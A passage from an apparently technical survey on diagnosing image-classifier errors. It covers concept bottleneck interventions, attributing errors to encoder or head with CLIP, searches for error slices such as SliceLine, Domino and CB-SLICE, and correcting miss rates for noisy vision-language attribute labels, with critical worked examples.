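where $L_Y$ measures errors in the label, $L_{C_j}$ measures errors in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With a small $\lambda$, the encoder can move its values away from the annotations whenever that improves the label. Koh and colleagues trained such an arthritis model with $\lambda = 0.01$, and replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error. On that model, the test would have blamed the label predictor for a mismatch between the two stages.

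The model that best suits the test may not be the most accurate. On the bird data, the joint model mislabelled 19.9% of images, against 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential model. The independent models did better once the researchers replaced the concepts. An auditor who trains an independent model just to run the test will explain that model's errors, which may differ from those of the model in use.

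The sequential and joint bird models add a complication because their label predictors take unbounded scores instead of probabilities. No particular score means "true", so the researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores for a concept that was present and the 5th for one that was absent. Training a joint model on probabilities instead made replacements work better, but raised its error before any replacement to 22.4%.

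The bird annotations also make the test look more successful than it is. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes in the training data, by majority vote, and used these species-level values for the replacements. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them. Replacing enough values therefore lets the label predictor identify the species, whether or not the encoder misread this particular bird. The researchers replaced only the attributes of visible parts, but they still call their results optimistic. Their X-ray data do not have this problem, since radiologists assessed each knee separately. In the X-ray test, replacing two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade.

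Leakage can also invalidate the test. If a concept's value carries extra information about the label, overwriting it removes that information along with the mistake. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) points out that a model that bypasses its named concepts should respond less to both correct and incorrect replacements. An auditor could therefore mistake a bypass for a faulty label predictor.

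### Splitting errors in an ordinary network

An ordinary network has no concept values to replace, but an auditor can still split it in two, as Abid and colleagues did for their search, and ask whether an error arose in the *encoder*, which produces the embedding, or the *head*, which produces the label. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) tried to assign errors to one part or the other by using CLIP to interpret the embedding. They studied a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as trucks, ships and frogs, with 96.73% accuracy.

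Like Canizales and colleagues, they translated the network's embeddings into CLIP's with a linear map, $r(z) = Mz + d$, which they fitted on the training images so that each mapped embedding came as close as possible to CLIP's own. To classify an image, CLIP picks the class whose caption is most similar to the embedding. For each image that the network got wrong and CLIP got right, they then gave CLIP's classifier the network's mapped embedding:

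- If the classifier now chose a different label, they counted an encoder error. One misclassified ship came out as a frog, so the embedding itself seemed to be wrong.
- If the classifier still chose the right label, they counted a head error. Another ship came out as a ship, although the network had called it a dog.

An image with faults in both stages counts as an encoder error because anyone who repairs the encoder has to update the head anyway.

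The network misclassified 28 of the 502 trucks in the test set. CLIP classified 22 of those 28 correctly, and the method sorted these 22 into 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors. Across all ten classes, the network misclassified 163 images. CLIP classified 145 of them correctly, and the method sorted these into 61 encoder errors and 84 head errors.

The sorting assumes that CLIP is right, so it leaves out the six trucks that CLIP also got wrong. Errors that both models make may well have different causes from the rest. The sorting could leave out many errors in poor lighting, because this version of CLIP was only 14.8% accurate when the researchers varied the brightness. The method also depends on the map, which explains about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. If the unexplained part is what separates trucks from cars, the method will attribute an error to the encoder even when the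 embedding is sound.

Hu and colleagues checked the method by randomizing some of the network's weights, so that they knew where the fault was:

| Where they planted the fault | Encoder errors | Head errors | Share assigned to the right part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original network) | 61 | 84 | Unknown |
| Throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 | 91% |
| In the head | 101 | 4,571 | 98% |
| In one late block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 | 28% |
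| In the same block, counted as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 | 90% |

The second and third rows look impressive, partly because the test for the head was easy. A fault in the head leaves the embeddings unchanged, and CLIP's classifier could label nearly all of them correctly, so almost any new error had to count as a head error. The row for the head also includes some false alarms. The number of errors attributed to the encoder rose from 61 to 101 although the encoder was the same, so the original head must have labelled at least 40 of these embeddings correctly. This is only about 1% of the correctly labelled images, but the rate could be higher for difficult ones.

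The fourth row shows a bigger problem, because the fault was in the encoder but the method attributed 72% of the errors to the head. The researchers found this surprising and left more precise localization to future work. A likely reason is that the damaged block changed the embeddings in a way that the map could handle but the head could not. A "head error" would then show that the embedding still contains enough information for the right label, but not that the head is the part to repair.

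These detection rates show roughly how uncertain the original split is. If the method catches 91% of encoder faults, 61 detections imply about 67 encoder errors among the 145. If it catches only 28%, they imply more than 200, so all 145 could be encoder errors. Natural errors may not resemble either kind of planted fault, but the split of roughly 40% to 60% is too uncertain to plan a repair around.

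Hu and colleagues also looked for the concepts the encoder misread in the trucks. They tested pairs of concepts, checking for example whether a mapped embedding was closer to "wheels" than to "tail", and looked for comparisons that came out right less often in misclassified trucks than in correctly classified ones. Ten comparisons that should hold for trucks showed large differences, of 0.25 to 0.45, in the encoder errors. Eight of the ten involved wheels or text, and the researchers suggest that the network has trouble with these two concepts.

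With eight trucks, however, a difference of 0.25 amounts to about two images. The network also did poorly at identifying text in the trucks it classified correctly. The researchers cite as further support that the average difference is larger for encoder errors (0.115) than for head errors (0.077), but this is partly a result of the sorting, which counted errors as encoder errors when CLIP did not recognize their embeddings as trucks. Encoder errors are also the smaller group, so chance alone would make their average difference about 1.3 times as large as that of head errors, compared with the observed ratio of 1.5.

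An auditor can allow for errors in the tool that reads a model's representations instead of assuming it is always right. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) did this for two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If a model says that a red traffic light is green, either its representation lacks the evidence for red, or the evidence is there and the model failed to use it. Audits of driving models make a similar distinction between perceptual and cognitive failures. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that looks for evidence of the right answer in the model's representation of the object.

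To allow for the probe's mistakes, they also ran it on images in which the relevant object was harder to see, for instance because of blurring. Let $q$ be the share of errors for which the probe finds no evidence in the original image, and $q_-$ the share for which it finds none in the degraded image. The true share of errors with unused evidence, $\mu$, then satisfies

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{q}{q_-}$$

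provided that the probe reports "no evidence" at least as often when the evidence is really missing as it does for the degraded images. The less reliable the probe is on degraded images, the lower the bound. The direct estimates were that 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's involved unused evidence, and the lower bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%.

The bounds are only as reliable as the assumption behind them, but Veikherman and colleagues also tested their diagnosis by increasing the model's attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not. The percentages are high partly because the probe received the object's location from human annotations, whereas the model had to find the object itself. The model may never have located some of the "unused" evidence.

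### Following an error through several layers

A split into two stages is coarse for a network with dozens of layers. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, build an *interlayer concept graph*, which links each concept to the concepts it contributes to in a later layer. They find the concepts by clustering the network's internal values at individual image locations, and name each cluster after the image regions that activate it. They make the links by estimating how much the strength of an earlier concept affects a later one.

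In their example, a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tiger cat as a boxer dog. In the graph, the lower half of the picture activates concepts such as "striped feline legs", which lead to "tiger cat". The upper half activates boxer concepts, which lead to the wrong label. The researchers conclude that the network failed to resolve the conflict between the two routes.

They call this evaluation qualitative. Their quantitative test, on 100 images, removed earlier concepts in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly a later concept weakened. Their method of estimating links between concepts ranked the influential ones better than the alternatives they tried. The test did not cover the explanation of the cat. They could have tested that explanation by removing the boxer concepts and checking whether the label changed to "tiger cat", but they don't report doing so. Without annotations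 for these concepts, it is also hard to say whether the network misread the upper half or weighed two reasonable readings badly.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses two levels of concepts and labels, so an auditor can check whether the model got the broad category right before looking at the specific class. In one example, the broad category was right, but the model labelled a bell tower as a church because of the concept "a bell". The researchers reduced the weight of "a bell" for churches, increased it for bell towers, and got the right label. In another example, both levels were wrong, so they corrected the broad category and limited the specific classes to that category. The label became correct, but this is weak evidence about the cause of the error. Their 1,000 ImageNet classes fall into 61 categories, so the restriction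 leaves about 16 candidates on average and would correct many errors whatever their cause.

Xie and colleagues say that this kind of debugging is hard to measure and leave a standardized assessment to future work. They asked 50 people to rate explanations for 35 images, and the average accuracy rating was 3.38 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for a single-level model. Because people cannot see what the model computed, these ratings measure whether an explanation convinces them.

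In a linear label predictor, a concept contributes its value multiplied by a weight, so an auditor can get the same correction for one image by changing either. A successful correction therefore doesn't show which of the two was wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a model that predicted "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture showed no such sign. The concept value was wrong, but the correction removed the link between the concept and the class. This fixed the prediction for that picture, but it would also remove a useful clue for recognizing real barbershops with signs.

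## Finding groups of errors that share an attribute

After tracing one wrong label to a cause, such as the barbershop sign, an engineer has to search the whole test set for error slices (groups of errors that share an attribute) to find out how many other errors have the same cause.

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, found such groups without a list of attributes. They passed ImageNet photographs through a second network, one trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because people can more easily recognize what such a network's features respond to. For each class, they picked the 20 features that were most informative about the errors and fitted a small decision tree to separate errors from correct answers. One tree split the purses by a feature that responds to buckles. The classifier mislabelled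 31% of all purses, but 42% of those in which the feature was weak and, by implication, only 21% of the others.

The feature had only a number, 1456, so people had to look at the images that activated it most and work out that it meant "buckle". This does not always work, because some features respond to two things at once, such as sky and wires. Later methods find names in one of two ways. Some start with named attributes and search their combinations for high error rates, while others cluster the images first and then describe the clusters. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) call these approaches "tag-then-slice" and "slice-then-tag" in *HiBug2*.

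### Searching combinations of listed attributes

SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm published in 2021, searches a table with one row per example. Each row holds the example's attribute values and the model's error on it. The search scores every single attribute value, then every pair of values, and so on up to a depth that the user sets. In the version that Gannamaneni and colleagues use, the score of a group $S$ in a dataset $D$ is

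$$\alpha\,\frac{\bar e_S-\bar e_D}{\bar e_D}-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{|D|-|S|}{|S|}$$

where $\bar e$ is an error rate and $|\cdot|$ a number of examples. The first part rewards an error rate above the average, and the second penalizes small groups. With the default $\alpha = 0.95$, a group that makes up a tenth of the data scores above zero if its error rate is about 1.5 times the average. A group that makes up a hundredth needs more than six times the average.

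Applied to the invented pedestrians in dark clothing from the beginning, the formula gives these scores:

| Group | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 180 | 35% | 2.02 |
| Night, other clothing | 100 | 35% | 1.80 |
| Night, dark clothing | 80 | 35% | 1.67 |
| Dark clothing | 100 | 29% | 1.25 |

The search ranks night first, and the two rows below it show that clothing makes no difference at night. A combinatorial search can therefore reveal a confounder if the list of attributes includes it.

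Chen and colleagues try to make the list of attributes more complete. They found that earlier lists focused on the main object, so they have a GPT model propose attributes of the object, the background and the image as a whole. They also show it pairs of images from the dataset and ask for attributes that distinguish them. The model then tags every image.

Longer lists make the search much larger, so HiBug2 discards any group with fewer than ten images, together with all its subgroups. None of those subgroups could have ten images, because adding an attribute to a description never adds images to the group. HiBug2 also builds a larger combination only if it has kept every smaller combination within it. Chen and colleagues report that their search is 510 times faster than a naive one.

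The same shortcut does not work for error rates, because a group with an ordinary error rate can contain a subgroup with a very high one. Konforti and colleagues give an example in which a model has to predict the sum of two handwritten digits in a picture. Their validation set has 1,000 pictures with a 1 on the left, and the accuracies they report for one model imply that it mislabelled about 4% of these, close to its overall error rate. But 25 of the 1,000 have a second 1 on the right and no red colouring, and the model got all 25 wrong. A search that dropped "1 on the left" because its error rate looked normal could miss them.

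### Groups that look weak by chance

Gannamaneni and colleagues searched nine yes/no attributes, taken up to two at a time. The number of candidate groups is

$$9\times 2+\binom{9}{2}\times 2^2=18+144=162$$

Adding combinations of three would bring the total to 834. With so many candidates, some groups will have high error rates by luck. Suppose that a model gets 10% of its images wrong and that its errors have nothing to do with any attribute on the list. An engineer uses a cut-off of 1.5 times the average, so she flags every group with an error rate of at least 15%:

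| Images in the group | Chance of reaching the cut-off | Expected false findings among 162 such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 43 |
| 50 | 12% | 20 |
| 100 | 7% | 12 |
| 200 | 1.6% | 3 |

With 1,000 images per group, false findings almost disappear. Real groups differ in size, and they also overlap, so false findings tend to occur in related groups. If the people with hats in a test set happen to be difficult for the model, the smiling people with hats probably are too, and an engineer may mistake the second finding for confirmation of the first.

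HiBug2's minimum group size of ten images keeps the search fast, but a group that small can easily have a high error rate by chance. SliceLine's default minimum is 1% of the data, which is 2,000 images in a set of 200,000, where chance hardly matters, but only ten in a set of 1,000. Singla and colleagues searched ImageNet's training images because there are about 1,300 per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. This gave them larger groups, but a classifier's errors on its training images may differ from its errors on new ones.

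A high minimum group size can also hide real faults. Konforti and colleagues' digit data contain two known faults, each affecting 25 of 3,775 validation images, so a minimum of 1% would exclude both. But 25 errors in 25 images are clearly not a coincidence when the overall error rate is about 4%. A better approach is to keep the minimum low, search one half of the test set for suspicious groups, and then measure their error rates on the other half. Groups whose error rates were high by chance will usually fall back towards the average.

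*GH-ESD* checks whether errors become more frequent as objects better fit a description, instead of applying a cut-off to the group's error rate. A vision-language model scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits a description, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". The method considers only scores above 0.5, fits straight lines within a sliding window, and keeps the description if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. Choosing the steepest of many lines makes it more likely that a description passes by chance. The smallest windows can contain about five objects. If their scores run from 0.90 to 0.94 and the only error is on the highest-scoring object, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. The paper also includes a safer test, which requires a rank correlation that is both strong and statistically significant.

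For object detection, *GH-ESD* scores each object in an image separately. Some earlier methods count the whole image as an error if any box in it is wrong, so a missed cyclist also counts as an error for the pedestrians around him. *GH-ESD* can also use descriptions of how objects relate, such as "occluded by a car".

To test it, three researchers defined 42 groups of typical errors, half for detection and half for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. On the detection groups, 73% of the ten top-ranked examples belonged to the right group, compared with 63% for earlier methods. However, the researchers replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the 42 groups. Real test sets also contain errors that fit no group, and the benchmark cannot show whether these would produce false findings.

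### Clustering first and describing later

Spotlight and Domino, both from 2022, don't need a list of attributes. Spotlight looks for regions in the tested model's embedding where the loss is high, and people then have to work out what the images there have in common. Domino uses CLIP's embedding to cluster images that are similar and on which the model makes similar mistakes. It then searches a collection of phrases for those whose CLIP embeddings best fit each cluster.

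This approach can find a weakness that nobody thought to list, but nearby images in an embedding may not share any property that a person can name. Chen and colleagues point out that CLIP's embedding mixes many attributes, and cite nonsensical descriptions from such methods, such as "a photo of setup by banana".

Gannamaneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with annotated attributes. They tested a general image classifier, ViT-B-16, which should have labelled every picture "person". It got 5.6% of them wrong, often answering "artifact". When they searched the annotated attributes, the five weakest groups all wore hats:

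| Group found from annotated attributes | Images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 2,947 | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 6,267 | 51% |
| Hat, young | 6,937 | 50% |
| Hat, no goatee | 8,284 | 46% |
| Hat, not bald | 9,795 | 44% |

These five groups partly repeat one another, so they don't amount to five separate findings. The classifier does poorly on people wearing hats, and worse on women wearing hats. The group without beards probably ranks second because it includes the women. HiBug2 removes a group if the model does better on it than on the larger group it belongs to, which would remove some of this repetition.

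Gannamaneni and colleagues then measured how much the top group from each of three methods overlapped with the five groups in the table. The methods were Domino, Spotlight and one by Jain and colleagues, which uses a support-vector machine, a type of linear classifier, to separate errors from correct predictions in CLIP's embedding. The measure of overlap, the Jaccard coefficient, is the number of images in both groups divided by the number in at least one of them, so 1 means that the groups are identical.

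| Method | Images in its top group | Error rate | Jaccard overlap with the five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13 to 0.24 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31 to 0.32 |
| Support-vector method | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11 to 0.16 |

Such low overlaps may mean that the clusters are too vague for an engineer to use. Domino's top group contains 64% of all the classifier's errors, and Gannamaneni and colleagues doubt that one property could explain so many. They also inspected samples from all three groups and found it hard to say what set them apart. But they acknowledge that the clusters may instead reflect real weaknesses that were missing from the list of nine attributes.

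The Jaccard coefficient is low whenever two groups differ greatly in size. Spotlight's 4,050 images could not have scored above 0.41 against the 9,795 people with hats who were not bald, even if all of them had belonged to that group. The actual score of 0.31 implies that about 3,300 of them did. Roughly four fifths of Spotlight's top group therefore wore hats, so Spotlight had largely found the same weakness, though it did not provide a description of it. The support-vector method's description, "a photo of a person wearing a hat", identified the weakness but missed the difference between women and men.

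By contrast, hats cannot explain all the errors in Domino's group. By the same calculation, about 4,200 of its images show people with hats, but the group contains about 7,200 errors, so at least 3,000 must come from other images. Domino's descriptions of the group include "vocalist" and "band", so the images may show microphones or instruments, which could plausibly lead a classifier to answer "artifact". Nobody tested this, but an engineer could do so in an afternoon by labelling a few hundred of the images and comparing error rates with and without a microphone.

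Clusters can suggest attributes missing from the list, and a search over annotated attributes can then show whether those attributes are associated with errors.

### Clustering errors by their concept values

Konforti and colleagues combine clustering with names in CB-SLICE, which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It works on a concept bottleneck model and clusters the errors by the model's own concept values, so every dimension of the clustering already has a name. The first step reduces the number of concepts. For each misclassified image, the method estimates how much the prediction would change if someone intervened on concept $i$:

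$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{KL}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_i\,D_{KL}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the concept, and $\hat y$ is its predicted distribution over the labels. The other two distributions are the model's predictions after an intervention sets the concept to 0 or 1. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. The method averages the score over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

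Suppose a model wrongly gives a landbird an 80% probability of being a waterbird, partly because it assigns a probability of 0.7 to "medium size". Konforti and colleagues train their label predictor on rounded concept values, so 0.7 already counts as 1, and setting the concept to 1 changes nothing. If setting it to 0 lowers the probability of "waterbird" to 30%, the divergence between the two predictions is 0.58 and the score is 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.17. If the model had assigned "medium size" a probability of 0.99, the score would be only 0.006, although the correction would fix the label just as well. Because the formula weights each intervention by the probability the model assigns to the inserted value, it tends to overlook concepts that the model gets wrong with high confidence. CB-SLICE already requires annotated concepts, so it could avoid this problem by inserting the true value instead.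 The filter still helped in a test on bird photographs, where it produced better groups than clustering on all the concepts.

In the second step, the method converts the remaining concept values to log-odds and fits a Gaussian mixture, which models each cluster as a bell-shaped distribution. It adds two terms to the loss. The first is small if an image's cluster predicts its annotated concepts, and the second is small if the cluster predicts the concept values that the model assigned. Images in the same cluster should then have similar content and similar model errors. The researchers used 7 to 16 clusters, depending on the dataset and model type.

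The third step describes each cluster with keywords. The method intervenes on one concept at a time and measures how much the image's probabilities of belonging to each cluster change. The concepts with the largest effect become the cluster's keywords. A keyword is therefore a concept whose change would tend to move images out of the cluster, which is not necessarily the concept whose change would correct the label. To find out which concept would correct the label, an engineer still has to replace the concept value and look at the prediction.

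### How well CB-SLICE recovers known faults

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known faults. In Waterbirds, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so models tend to fail on the exceptions. In CelebA, the task is to tell men from women, and one known fault concerns blond men. MetaShift has mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs. MNIST-Sum consists of digit pairs, where nine tenths of the (1, 1) pairs are red and (2, 2) pairs are rare.

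They used two measures. *Precision@10* takes the ten images that fit a discovered group best and gives the share of them that belong to the known group. *Purity* (the paper calls it matched ground-truth group frequency) gives this share for the whole discovered group. Both measures use the best match for each known group and average over the known groups. The results for jointly trained concept bottleneck models were:

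| Dataset | Precision@10, Domino | Precision@10, CB-SLICE | Purity, Domino | Purity, CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE also beat Domino on sequentially trained models, although the Waterbirds precision scores were closer there, at 0.78 and 0.72.

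Part of this lead comes from the set-up, because CB-SLICE clusters only the errors, while Domino also clusters the images that the model got right. The reported accuracies imply about 95 errors on the Waterbirds validation set, of which 30 are landbirds on water and 16 are waterbirds on land. Ten images picked at random would therefore give an average precision of about 0.24 if they came from the errors, but less than 0.03 if they came from the whole set. Domino's purity is also lower because it divided 3,696 images into only four groups, which are so large that most of their images will fall outside the known faults. Konforti and colleagues suggest that their method's advantage comes from working only on errors. A fairer comparison would run Domino on the same errors.

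CB-SLICE also received annotated concepts that include the attributes responsible for the faults, such as the lake behind a bird or the red colour of a digit. The tests show that CB-SLICE can find a fault when the right concept is among them, but they do not show what happens when that concept is missing.

HiBug2 received the same annotations in this comparison instead of its usual automatic tags, yet it scored only 0.5 for precision and 0.56 for purity on the jointly trained MNIST-Sum model. A complete search over up to three concepts should have scored 1 on both, because "2 on the left, 2 on the right" describes one fault exactly and "1 on the left, 1 on the right, not red" describes the other. The scores are consistent with a search that found the first group and then stopped at "1 on the left, 1 on the right", where only a tenth of the images lack the red colour. Whatever the reason,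 this result is weak evidence of what an exhaustive search can do.

### Misread concepts and rare combinations

The clusters fall into two kinds, which correspond to the two stages at which a concept bottleneck model can go wrong.

In some clusters, the model misread the keywords. One contains landbirds that the model called waterbirds after wrongly reading them as "medium size". About 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized in the data are waterbirds, so this mistake pushes the prediction toward waterbird. The usual explanation, that the model relies on the background, doesn't fully account for these errors, since the model classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly. In another cluster, the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and predicted a sum of 5 instead of 6. More varied examples of handwritten 3s would probably help.

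In other clusters, the model identified every keyword correctly but still predicted the wrong label, typically because the combination was rare in training. For example, it recognized both digits in the pair (2, 2) but gave their sum as 5. The label predictor's single linear layer can add two digits $l$ and $r$ by giving each possible sum $s$ the score $2s(l+r)-s^2$, which is highest when $s=l+r$. The design did not force the error, and a shortage of training examples is a plausible cause. Blond men without big noses are also rare, making up about 1.5% of the men in the photographs, while blond women without big noses make up about 22% of the women. In such cases, the engineer needs more examples of the combination.

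It is less clear why the model mislabels (1, 1) pairs that are not red. Konforti and colleagues count them as a rare combination, but the model may also have learned to use red as a sign that the sum is 2. An engineer could check by setting the value for "red" to 1 for these images. If the predicted label becomes correct, the model was relying on the colour.

### Where CB-SLICE applies

To use CB-SLICE on a model without a concept bottleneck, an engineer would have to train a second model that has one, and its errors can differ considerably from those of the original. On MetaShift, an ordinary network classified 76% of the indoor dogs correctly, while the jointly trained bottleneck model classified 42% correctly. On Waterbirds, the figures for waterbirds on land were 75% and 64%. The faults that CB-SLICE recovered were therefore more severe than those in an ordinary network trained on the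 same data, which probably made them easier to find.

The method also depends on concept labels that are accurate and cover the cause of the errors, as Konforti and colleagues acknowledge. The clustering uses the annotated values directly, so mistakes in them can change which errors are grouped together. If the list of concepts lacks the relevant one, the method will still assign keywords to the clusters, just as the counterfactual search still returned concepts.

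Some groups, such as the misread 3s, matched none of the known faults. These are potentially the most useful, because nobody knew about them. Konforti and colleagues judged them only by looking at examples, which they chose using a score that favours compact groups with consistent wrong labels. They did not measure how many of these groups describe a weakness that would reappear in new data. An engineer could test a group by collecting new images that fit its keywords and comparing the model's error rate on them with its average error rate.

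## When attribute labels come from another model

The search for weak groups in CelebA could use attributes that annotators had already assigned to every face. For street scenes, Gannamaneni and colleagues had to use CLIP to label most attributes. BDD100k, a set of driving images, records whether a pedestrian is hidden, but not the pedestrian's age or clothing colour. They chose CLIP over the GPT-based labellers in other methods because it needs less computing power.

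A labeller's mistakes can distort the search in two ways. If CLIP labels easily detected pedestrians in lighter clothes as "dark clothing", this makes a real weakness look smaller. If the pedestrians it mislabels are hard to detect for some other reason, dark clothing can look like a weakness even though it doesn't make detection harder.

### How good the labels are

CLIP labels a person's age by choosing between captions such as "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person". In *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2023) used several captions for each value, including some with "man" or "lady" in place of "person", and compared the labels with CelebA's annotations. The gender labels were 99% accurate and the baldness labels 93%, but only 19% of the people CLIP labelled bald were bald according to the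 annotations. Only about 2% of the people in CelebA are bald, so mistakes on a small share of everyone else can outnumber the bald people.

CLIP is less accurate on pedestrians. In simulated street scenes, it labelled shirt colour correctly for 45% of them and trouser colour correctly for 17%. Its shirt and trouser labels had a correlation of 0.90, and the researchers believe it mostly responds to the dominant colour in the picture. An error slice called "black trousers" might therefore consist of people in black coats, or of dark pictures.

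Other vision-language models have the same problem to varying degrees. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measured precision (the share of "present" labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that get the label). On the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, G-DINO scored above 90% on both. On CelebA, the best model, LLaVA, scored just over 67% on both. On Shapes3d, the best model, CLIP, scored barely 30%, although the concepts there are colours and shapes that probably appeared in such models' training data. A labeller that does well on one collection may therefore do badly on another.

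### Undoing the dilution

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 wear dark clothes. The labelling model finds 60 of these and wrongly adds 40 others, so its "dark clothing" group also has 100 people. The detector misses 40% of the people in dark clothes and 5% of the rest. In the labelled group, it misses 24 of the 60 and 2 of the 40, so the measured miss rate is 26% instead of 40%.

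Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse this dilution with some algebra. Let $p$ be the precision of the "present" labels and $q$ the precision of the "absent" labels. In the example, $p$ is 60/100 = 0.6 and $q$ is 860/900 = 0.956. If $a$ and $b$ are the true miss rates with and without the attribute, the observed rates in the two labelled groups are

$$e_{\text{present}} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b \qquad\qquad e_{\text{absent}} = (1-q)\,a + q\,b$$

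and solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{e_{\text{present}}\,q + e_{\text{absent}}\,(p-1)}{p+q-1}$$

The detector misses 59 of the 900 people labelled "absent", or 6.6%. The formula then gives (0.26 × 0.956 − 0.066 × 0.4) / 0.556, which is 40%, the true rate.

The two equations assume independence, meaning that the detector misses people in dark clothes equally often whether or not the labeller recognised the clothes, and likewise for people in other clothes.

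The denominator measures how informative the labels are. The attribute's share is $p$ in the group labelled "present" and $1-q$ in the group labelled "absent", so if $p+q=1$ the two groups have the same mix of people and no formula can separate them. Gannamaneni and colleagues discard groups whose denominator is close to zero. Subtracting the observed rate from both sides shows why a small denominator is dangerous:

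$$a - e_{\text{present}} = \frac{1-p}{p+q-1}\,\big(e_{\text{present}} - e_{\text{absent}}\big)$$

The correction multiplies the observed gap between the two groups and adds the result to the observed rate. The multipliers below follow from the precisions in the 2023 CelebA test:

| Attribute | $p$ | $q$ | Denominator | Points added per point of observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
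| Smiling | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.4 |
| Hat | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Goatee | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Bald | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| Pale skin | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 19 |

For pale skin, a chance difference of one percentage point between the groups would turn into a weakness of about 20 points.

As long as the denominator in the second formula is positive, the correction always widens the gap between the groups. It can therefore restore a diluted weakness but can't shrink a false one. The check on the denominator is the only protection against false weaknesses.

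### Checking 60 labels by hand

The engineer needs people to estimate $p$ and $q$. For each attribute value that CLIP had assigned, Gannamaneni and colleagues drew 60 images at random and checked how many of the labels were right. They checked the driving and rail images by eye, and compared the CelebA labels with the existing annotations. If we assume beforehand that every precision is equally likely, 48 correct labels out of 60 give an estimate of 49/62, or 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

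Sixty images are enough if the labels are fairly good. In the example, the standard deviation of $p$ would be about 0.06, and an error that large would move the corrected rate from 40% to 37% or 44%. For pale skin, though, the standard deviation is about 0.03, which is more than half of the denominator, so the corrected rate would be meaningless.

Checking every pair of attributes would take too much work, so the method estimates a pair's precision by multiplying the precisions of its two attributes. This assumes that mistakes about one attribute are unrelated to mistakes about the other. The assumption would probably fail for the colours of shirts and trousers, because CLIP tends to give both the same colour.

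People also make mistakes when they label concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked 125 online workers to mark which concepts were present in an image. The workers recognised 72% of those present on average when given a list of 8 concepts, but only 57% when given 32. Someone who checks labels for an audit should therefore look for one attribute at a time. Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians who appeared small in the driving images, partly because neither CLIP nor people could judge their attributes, so the study's precision estimates don't apply to distant pedestrians.

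Hand-made labels can be used to improve a model's attribute labels as well as to check them. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) spreads a small number of expert annotations to similar images in a vision-language model's embedding space. It uses a Gaussian process, which gives an uncertainty for each concept value. The resulting labels were more accurate than those of earlier concept bottleneck models that learned from a vision-language model alone, and they improved steadily as experts annotated more images. The method is meant for training concept bottleneck models, but an engineer could also use it in an audit. Simply dropping the images with uncertain labels could hide the detector's errors, though, because these may be the dark or crowded images that it gets wrong.

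### Shared blind spots

The labeller and the detector use the same pixels. If a street is too dark for CLIP to identify what a woman at the kerb is wearing, the detector may miss her. If a van hides most of her coat, both models have less visual information. The labeller then overlooks the attribute in the same people the detector misses, which violates the assumption that the two models' errors are independent.

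In the example, suppose the detector misses only 20% of the 60 people in dark clothes whom the labeller labels correctly, but 70% of the 40 it labels incorrectly. The detector then misses 12 + 28 = 40 of the 100 people in dark clothes, so the true miss rate is still 40%. But the group labelled "dark clothing" now contains only 14 misses, and the correction recovers very little of the difference.

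A shared blind spot can also create a weakness. Suppose that dark clothes are harmless and the detector misses 5% of the people who wear them. The 40 people whom the labeller wrongly adds are standing in shadow, which makes their clothes look dark, and the detector misses 40% of them for the same reason. The table compares all three cases:

| Case | True miss rate | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
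| Misses don't depend on whether the label is right | 40% | 26% | 40% |
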